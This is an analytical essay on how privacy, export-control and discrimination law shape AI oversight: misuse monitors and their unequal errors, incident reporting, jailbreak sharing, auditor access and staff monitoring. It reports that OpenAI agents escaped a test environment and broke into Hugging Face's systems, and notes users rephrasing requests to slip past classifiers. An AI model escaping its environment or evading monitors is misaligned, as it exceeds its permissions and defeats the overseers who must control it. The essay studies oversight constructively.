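For the third purpose, restricting dangerous capabilities, access briefly depended on citizenship in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order applied to foreign people anywhere, including foreign employees of Anthropic in the United States. The government was reportedly concerned that users could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software weaknesses.

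Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed that the bypass was serious, but said the company had to switch off both models for all customers to comply because it could not separate users by nationality at short notice. Geoffrey Mattson, who runs the identity security company SecureAuth, told Willing (2026), in *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, that login information is "hardly rigorous" evidence of who is using a model. He expects AI companies to adopt customer checks like those of banks. His company sells identity products, so he has an interest in that prediction, but the shutdown supports his point that providers don't reliably know who their users are.

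Anthropic would have needed to know whether each user was a foreign national, both for direct users and for people who reached the models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised business customers to find out which of their users were foreign nationals, including those whose requests reached the models automatically.

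On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5 only. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the withdrawal expressly covered access by foreign people inside the United States.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised three times since 2009 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. It also notes that a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had asked the administration to state its standards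 and explain how it would avoid cutting off foreign employees who posed no real risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule in November, but it concerns chips and servers, not the nationality of people who use a model.

A provider that turned foreigners away without a government order could break the law. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate against customers based on citizenship or immigration status, except where federal law requires it.

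### Citizenship and hiring

Employers have faced this conflict for decades. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Yet the Immigration and Nationality Act restricts hiring discrimination based on citizenship or immigration status, and Title VII forbids discrimination based on national origin.

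The two sets of rules are mostly compatible if an employer reads the export rules correctly. The export rules let "U.S. persons" use controlled technology without a licence, and this group includes citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. An employer that limits a job to citizens therefore excludes people whom the export rules allow to use the technology.

General Motors made a related mistake in its export checks, and in 2023 the Justice Department announced that the company would pay $365,000 in civil penalties. General Motors had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. It had also combined its export checks with its checks of permission to work, and so demanded unnecessary documents from new employees who were not citizens. The settlement required it to separate the two. The law firm Pillsbury quotes guidance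 from the same month in which the government warned employers not to cite export rules as a reason to limit jobs to citizens.

Anthropic described the June order as covering every "foreign national", but Mayer Brown uses the export term "foreign person", which normally excludes permanent residents. An employer that followed the broader wording could have repeated General Motors' error by cutting off employees with green cards.

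Anti-discrimination law makes exceptions for restrictions that actually apply. The law firm Covington (2024) explains that the immigration statute permits citizenship requirements based on a law, regulation or government contract, and that Title VII has a national security exception. An AI company can therefore deny a Chinese engineer on a work visa access to controlled technology while it waits for a licence, but refusing to interview anyone from China would be much harder to defend.

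Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends vetting employees according to the harm their access could do. Most would need only a check of their status and of government lists, while staff who could copy a model's weights would face close scrutiny of their finances and foreign contacts. The vetting would affect many people, since roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 estimate. This approach is fairer than a rule based on nationality, but a test based on regular travel to China or ties to people there will still burden employees of Chinese origin more than others.

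Privacy law also applies to vetting. California requires an employer that buys an investigative report on someone to disclose the inquiry, get the person's written authorisation and let them request a copy. However, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that employers shouldn't share counterintelligence assessments with candidates. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send companies only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but an engineer who lost access could not correct errors in the report, and would struggle to prove discrimination if the real reason was national origin.

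### Who gets flagged by mistake

A misuse monitor can also make more mistakes about one group than another. Suppose it scans the chats of 100,000 harmless users in each of two groups, and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of one group and 0.5 percent of the other. It would flag 200 harmless users in the first group and 500 in the second, so those in the second would be two and a half times as likely to have a reviewer read their chats.

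Early evidence of unequal errors came from social media. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes two studies from 2019. In one, models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The other found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. Part of the bias came from the people labelling the training data, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect. Errors can also vary by religion. In May 2021 Instagram hid the hashtag for Jerusalem's Al-Aqsa mosque from search results, because a contractor had taken the name from a list that included an armed group.

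*How AI Fails* (2025) compared a toxicity model's scores for posts in African American and standard American English, and found more false alarms for African American English at every threshold. Making the model stricter or more lenient for all posts therefore wouldn't have removed the gap.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on hateful and harmless statements in eleven languages. The larger of two Qwen3Guard models wrongly flagged 20 to 31 percent of the harmless statements, depending on the language, with English in the middle at 26 percent. The share of hateful statements it missed varied much more. Among those without slurs, it missed 9 percent in English, 63 percent in Arabic and 77 percent in Hindi written in Latin letters.

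A company that published only its false-alarm rate could look fair while giving Arabic speakers little protection. A simple word list in the same study recognised almost nothing in Arabic, so it wrongly flagged only 4 percent of harmless Arabic statements but missed every hateful one. The study's false-alarm rates are far higher than a provider would see in ordinary chats, because the harmless statements were chosen to resemble hate. Two of the study's three authors work for a company that sells safety software.

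*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) suggests that part of a measured gap in error rates can come from differences in the test statements about each group. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. When the wording was the same across groups, the model's excess error for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for certain groups.

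This suggests that the model reacted more to the words than to the mention of Black people. The false alarms can still harm Black users. If they are the main group who write those words to each other, a rule against the words has a disparate impact on them. The size of that impact depends on how often people write such things, which a set of test sentences can't show.

### When unequal errors are unlawful

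The European Union's Racial Equality Directive covers services offered to the public. Under the directive, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Language and dialect are not protected traits, but they can be closely tied to ethnic origin. EU law on religious discrimination mainly covers employment, so a wrongly flagged Muslim user may have to rely on national law.

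In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU Court of Justice considered a comparable safety measure. A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district to prevent tampering. The Court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim. But if the measure was otherwise neutral, the company still had to show that nothing less burdensome would work and that the disadvantage to residents was not excessive.

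A provider with 200 wrongful flags in one group and 500 in the other would face similar questions. If better training data would close the gap without letting more attackers through, the gap is hard to justify. The consequences of a flag also matter, because a brief human review is a smaller disadvantage than a ban or a police referral. Using a separate threshold for each ethnic group to fix the gap is risky, because it would be direct discrimination on its face.

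The result can also depend on which rates a court compares. New York City's audits of hiring tools compare the rates at which groups succeed. By that method, 99.5 percent of one group and 99.8 percent of the other avoid a flag, a ratio of 0.997, which looks nearly equal. Comparing the rates at which the groups are flagged, 0.5 and 0.2 percent, gives a ratio of 2.5. The second comparison describes the harm better, though the first shows that few users in either group suffer it.

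American federal law gives chatbot users little protection against unintended differences in a monitor's error rates between groups. The statute against racial discrimination in contracts requires intent, and the main disparate impact laws cover fields such as jobs and housing. If an employer used the monitor to discipline staff and it flagged speakers of African American English more often, an employee would have a better claim than a customer.

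Users see only their own flags, and providers usually don't know their users' ethnicity, so neither can easily find such a gap. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between false-flag rates of 0.2 and 0.5 percent, a provider would need about 6,000 harmless users known to belong to each group, and reviewers would have to confirm that the flagged ones were innocent. Smaller tests can also show a gap where none exists. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had the same 10 percent error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 cases in each would show an average gap of 9 percentage points between the best and worst languages.

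Article 4a of the AI Act could let a European provider ask volunteers for their ethnicity. The provider could also use proxies, which have the errors already described. Another method is to write the same harmless request in two dialects and compare the scores, which requires no personal data. *Not Safe for All* (2026) adds a control to this method in its audit of image generators' safety filters. It adds random typing errors to the standard English version until that version differs from the original as much as the dialect version does. If the filter blocks the dialect version more often than the version with typing errors, unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the result.

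## Which oversight proposals the law permits, changes or blocks

Many proposals for governing AI assume that someone can see how people and AI agents use a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a plan for independent audits of the leading AI companies, would let auditors at its second-highest level of assurance "examine any system, process, or decision". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) would have evaluators work inside a developer's offices with "access parity to internal employees conducting similar risk assessments". *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes "linking incident data to usage data" so that governments could trace a harm to how people had used a system.

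Stein and colleagues list users' privacy as an obstacle, and a footnote in *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions that privacy law limits access to some datasets. Neither details what an overseer would still see after the company complied with the law.

### Continuous monitoring of deployed models

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse when the system changes in an important way. Auditors would therefore have to keep tracking the system's answers, its configuration and "user behavior patterns".

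Most of this oversight needs no personal data. An auditor can send the model the same thousand invented questions every day and check whether the answers change, and the company can report each time it adjusts a filter. Privacy law matters mainly for the part that involves users' data. In Europe the main obstacle is Article 9 of the GDPR, because any large set of chats contains health data and no exception clearly covers general misuse monitoring.

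The safest arrangement is for the provider's own software to scan the chats and for the auditor to receive only weekly totals. But if flags for hacking fell from 900 to 600 a week after an update, the auditor couldn't tell from the totals whether fewer people had tried or whether they had learned to phrase their requests so that the classifier missed them. To find out, the auditor would have to read some unflagged chats.

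Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could start by collecting figures such as the number of users, use by industry and region, and how often a service is down. Britain's statistics office already receives totals from payment companies. Privacy law hardly affects such figures, but companies have a commercial reason to withhold them because competitors could use them to find gaps in the market.

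### Incident reports to governments

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a deadline that Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. The reports will go to the Department of Financial Services, which may accept federal rules as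 an alternative, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Article 73 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. This second duty will matter in practice once the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

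A developer can usually describe what its model did, and which safeguard failed, without naming anyone. If EU law requires the developer to send personal details, that requirement is also the legal basis for sending them. An American statute does not provide a legal basis under EU law, so a developer that wants to send a European user's details to California has to rely on legitimate interests.

Privacy law can require an organization to report an AI incident. If an AI agent breaks into a European hospital's database and copies patient records, the GDPR normally gives the hospital 72 hours to tell its data protection authority.

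The definitions of an incident exclude far more from reporting than privacy law does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that these events did not trigger California's reporting duty, which centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

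The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, defends precise triggers for incident reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad definitions would bury serious incidents under minor ones, and that near misses should be shared voluntarily. This is reasonable for trivial errors, but a break-in at another company is not trivial, and under a voluntary system the developer decides who hears about it.

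California also requires developers to send the Office summaries, every three months by default, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Office must restrict access to these summaries to staff who need to see them. The Office's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

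### Sharing threat information between developers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. They may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Companies also publish some of what they find. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven reports on misuse that OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025.

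A jailbreak is text, so developers can usually share it without revealing who wrote it. The Forum built its arrangements around intellectual property and antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. Privacy law becomes the main obstacle when a company wants to share a suspect's email or IP address.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share cyber threat information with the government and each other, as the Congressional Research Service explains. It protects them from some lawsuits if they meet conditions such as removing personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act first expired in September 2025, and Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* describes the short extensions that followed. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026.

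Industry groups want Congress to extend the cyber threat-sharing Act to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul insists on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Days after the Act expired in 2025, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) advised that companies could still share information, but without the Act's protection. The Act covers only threats to computer systems, so it wouldn't protect a developer that warned a competitor about someone asking how to make a pathogen.

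Europe has no equivalent legal protection. A recital to the GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest, which helps a company that shares an attacker's IP address after a particular attack. A permanent shared list of suspected criminals would be much harder to defend, partly because Article 10 restricts the use of data about offences. Developers can therefore share attack methods freely, but they can share names only case by case. Someone banned by one company can usually open an account with another, which won't know about the ban.

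### Access for outside auditors and researchers

Charnock and colleagues discuss challenges starting with intellectual property, followed by embarrassing or legally risky discoveries and the time assessments take. They hardly discuss user privacy because they deal mainly with how developers use AI internally.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was of this kind. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Their roughly 1,300 transcripts recorded AI agents in an internal test, so users' privacy can't explain most of these limits.

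Access to real chats raises a privacy problem. In Europe, the GDPR's Article 9 exception for scientific research applies only if EU or national law provides a basis for it. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data only from very large platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated, which excludes most chatbots. Article 4a of the EU AI Act bars outsiders from seeing sensitive data used for bias tests. In the United States, the main limits are usually customer contracts and companies' own privacy promises.

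A company can still ask users to donate their chats, or let auditors read a redacted sample on its own computers, as researchers do with health records. Donation works well for studying how people use AI for homework but poorly for studying crime, because people are unlikely to donate chats that incriminate them. Redaction can hide that two suspicious chats came from the same person. Auditors' notes may also end up in court. Charnock and colleagues mention that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

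Test queries can replace some of this access. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small decision-making models on invented data and had auditing software estimate how differently each one treated two groups. Asking more questions, or using more powerful auditing software, improved the estimates more than looking inside the models did. But inside access was decisive for detecting when a developer passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another.

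An auditor who can't see inside a hiring tool could therefore negotiate for more test queries. But the decision-making models used only five facts about each case, so this trade may work less well for real systems. Test queries also can't show what actual users are doing.

### Identity checks on buyers of computing power

Someone who rents enough chips can run a powerful model without its developer monitoring it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) therefore discusses having cloud companies check their customers' identities, as banks do, along with "automated monitoring of a targeted subset of cloud users' activities". It cites a think tank's objection that identity checks are incompatible with other rules, including those on privacy.

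That objection seems too strong. European banks already check identities because the law requires it, and most large buyers of computing power are companies, whose names and registration numbers aren't personal data. The personal data collected would mainly be details of the owners and of the person who signs the contract. But no general EU law requires cloud companies to make such checks, so the companies would have to rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis. Demanding a passport from everyone who rents a small server would probably breach the data minimisation principle, while checking only very large orders would be much easier to justify.

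A check that applies only to large orders is easy to evade. If the threshold were 1,000 chips, five front companies could each rent 900 without being checked. Identifying them would require data on who owns them. The EU Court of Justice ended general public access to ownership registers in 2022, so cloud companies have less data for verifying what their customers tell them.

Identity checks also don't show what customers do with the chips. A cloud company can watch for a sudden surge in computing without reading customers' content, but a surge could come from a drug company as easily as from a criminal. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, reading that content on the necessary scale would probably not be legally or commercially viable.

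### A developer's own staff

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check how well developers monitor their internal AI agents. These agents may have access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Monitoring an agent also means monitoring the employee who uses it, because the record shows who set the task and what they typed.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes software that looks for unapproved AI agents on employees' computers, and treats this as workplace surveillance. Under the GDPR, the employer can usually justify the monitoring by its interest in security, but must inform employees and should expect to carry out an impact assessment. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive. The detector therefore records which tools an agent has and which servers it contacts, but no content, passwords or full web addresses.

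This would catch an engineer who installed an agent without permission, but not one who used an approved agent to copy the weights. To catch the second engineer, the developer has to record what its approved agents do. It can justify those records more easily if reviewers see a staff code and learn the person's name only after activity is flagged. American developers have more freedom to do this, while German ones would probably need their works council's agreement.

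The table compares the six proposals by the four effects that law can have on a monitor.

| Proposal | What the law forbids | What it allows on conditions | What it makes more expensive | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Profiling users by religion or politics, in most cases (EU) | Automated scans with limited human review | Impact assessments and access controls | Health data that turn up in scanned chats (EU) |
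| Incident reports | Very little | Personal details that the report needs | Meeting several deadlines and definitions | Sending European users' data to American states |
| Threat sharing | Using the exchange to limit competition | Attack methods and technical traces | Removing unrelated personal data | Lists of suspects (EU), and liability if the 2015 Act lapses (US) |
| Auditor and researcher access | Access by other parties to Article 4a data (EU) | Donated chats, or redacted ones on company computers | Vetting, secure rooms and supervision | Independent research on full chats |
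| Identity checks for computing power | Passports from every small customer, probably (EU) | Checks on large orders | Verifying owners | Reading what customers run |
| Monitoring staff | Excessive permanent surveillance (EU) | Recording agents' actions after notice | Assessments and talks with works councils | Routine reading of employees' prompts |

### One attack on two companies' services

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about weaknesses in a water utility's remote-access software and pastes in some code. A comment in the code shows that another company's coding assistant wrote it. The chatbot company has his email address, IP addresses and 14 chats, one of which mentions his epilepsy. Nobody has been harmed yet. The chatbot company wants to tell the coding assistant's developer, a regulator and an outside evaluator about the case.

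| Recipient | If he is in the EU | If he is in the US |
|---|---|---|
| The coding company | The code and the method, plus his email and internet addresses if it needs them to find his account | The same, with legal protection while the 2015 Act lasts |
| A regulator | A description of the attack without his name | The same, with technical details for the federal cybersecurity agency |
| An outside evaluator | Redacted chats on the company's computers | The same, under a confidentiality agreement |

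The coding company needs only the addresses, not the chats, to find the man's account. The GDPR would normally require it to tell him that it had received his data, unless telling him would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots, restricts companies from disclosing the contents of chats but lets them give account details to other companies. Without the chats that name the water utility, though, the coding company may still mistake his requests for ordinary programming.

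The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers only part of this case, because its "threats" are attacks on AI models, not on water utilities. The chatbot company could share any jailbreak he used, which would count as a weakness, and evidence that its model helps with cyberattacks, which would count as a dangerous capability.

If the chatbot company had 500 suspicious accounts and didn't know which of them also used the coding assistant, sending the coding company all 500 email addresses would be hard to justify. The two companies could instead scramble their lists with two secret keys, as LinkedIn's teams do, and compare the results. If the coding company had 300 suspicious accounts and four matched, people would need to look at only those four. A careful attacker could defeat this by using a different email address for each service.

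No law clearly requires the company to report to the regulator. California's reporting duty mainly covers incidents that have killed or injured someone or that involve catastrophic risk, and the EU definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm. The company can still report voluntarily, and a regulator that oversees models needs to know how the safeguards failed but doesn't need the man's identity.

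If the company wants someone to stop him, it should go to the police. Under a recital to the GDPR, reporting a possible crime in an individual case is a legitimate interest unless a binding duty of secrecy forbids it. In the United States, the emergency exception would let the company give police the relevant chats if lives were in immediate danger.

The evaluator is supposed to find out why the safeguards failed, which requires knowing the wording of the chats but not the man's name or that he has epilepsy. European law complicates independent evaluation, as it does bias audits, because an evaluator who decides independently how to use the chats needs a separate legal basis.

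### Coaching conversations that a therapist can read

The conflict is milder where users have a professional who knows them and can read their conversations. Grow Therapy, an American company with a network of more than 25,000 clinicians, offers people in therapy an AI coach to use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations over about ten months.

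A second language model checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or violence by a partner. If the danger looks serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Software also scores every conversation for quality. Clinicians read some conversations, mainly those with safety alerts or low scores, plus a random sample. Only the therapist and designated quality staff may read individual conversations.

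Clinicians rated conversations flagged by the software as low quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. They also noticed that the software was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and the company adjusted it. A provider that let nobody read its users' chats would struggle to find such a mistake.

The law is easier to satisfy when an AI coach is used alongside a therapist than with a general chatbot. HIPAA lets healthcare providers use patient information for treatment and quality checks without asking for permission each time. Consent is also more meaningful if a client can refuse the coach and keep the therapist. Alerts go to someone who already knows the client.

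Reading fewer conversations may even be safer. Scult and colleagues cite research finding that people struggle to stay alert for rare events for more than half an hour, so clinicians who had to read everything would probably miss some of the worst cases.

The study has no comparison group and doesn't report how many crises the monitor missed. Three of its five authors work for Grow Therapy and a fourth advises it. The method requires a therapist to alert, and most chatbot users don't have one. A client who dislikes having their messages read can switch to an ordinary chatbot.

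### How much of the problem is privacy law?

Some people think privacy law seriously weakens oversight. They can point to the sharp fall in EU-related reports of child sexual abuse material after the legal basis for scanning messages disappeared in 2020. European providers also lack a clear exception for finding suicidal users. Goyal and colleagues report that companies resist giving auditors access because of privacy as well as trade secrecy.

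Others think that most obstacles are contractual, commercial or a matter of design. The experience of the largest developers mostly supports this view. The limit of seven questions for the Hugging Face investigators did not come from a privacy statute. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on its alternative to the 30-day retention rule and announced that alternative less than three months after the rule began, without any change in the law.

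This evidence comes mainly from work on internal agents, technical weaknesses and business customers, so it can't be extended to consumers' chats. Privacy law is a serious obstacle to bias testing in Europe and to any search for health or political content. It is a much smaller obstacle to reporting incidents, auditing internal systems and sharing jailbreaks.

A company may cite its users' privacy when it refuses to give an auditor access to data, even if it mainly wants to protect its trade secrets. The auditor can test this by offering to work with redacted data on the company's own computers. If the company still refuses, privacy probably wasn't its main reason.

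Privacy law protects people against abuse of safety monitoring, although advocates of both positions treat it mainly as a burden. A classifier that finds people planning an attack could, with a different instruction, find people planning a labor strike or asking about asylum. If governments could link usage data to individuals, they could run such searches themselves. Purpose limitation forbids a company from reusing its safety data in this way, and access logs record who viewed the data.

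Deleting chats may be the most useful protection, because the GDPR doesn't bind national security agencies, and they can't seize chats that no longer exist. But it also destroys evidence against attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes stolen customer data and threats to users' privacy among the risks auditors should examine.

At least one American regulator is looking at safety and privacy together. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). A company that keeps more chats to explain safety incidents may have to show the same agency that its privacy policy allowed it to keep them.
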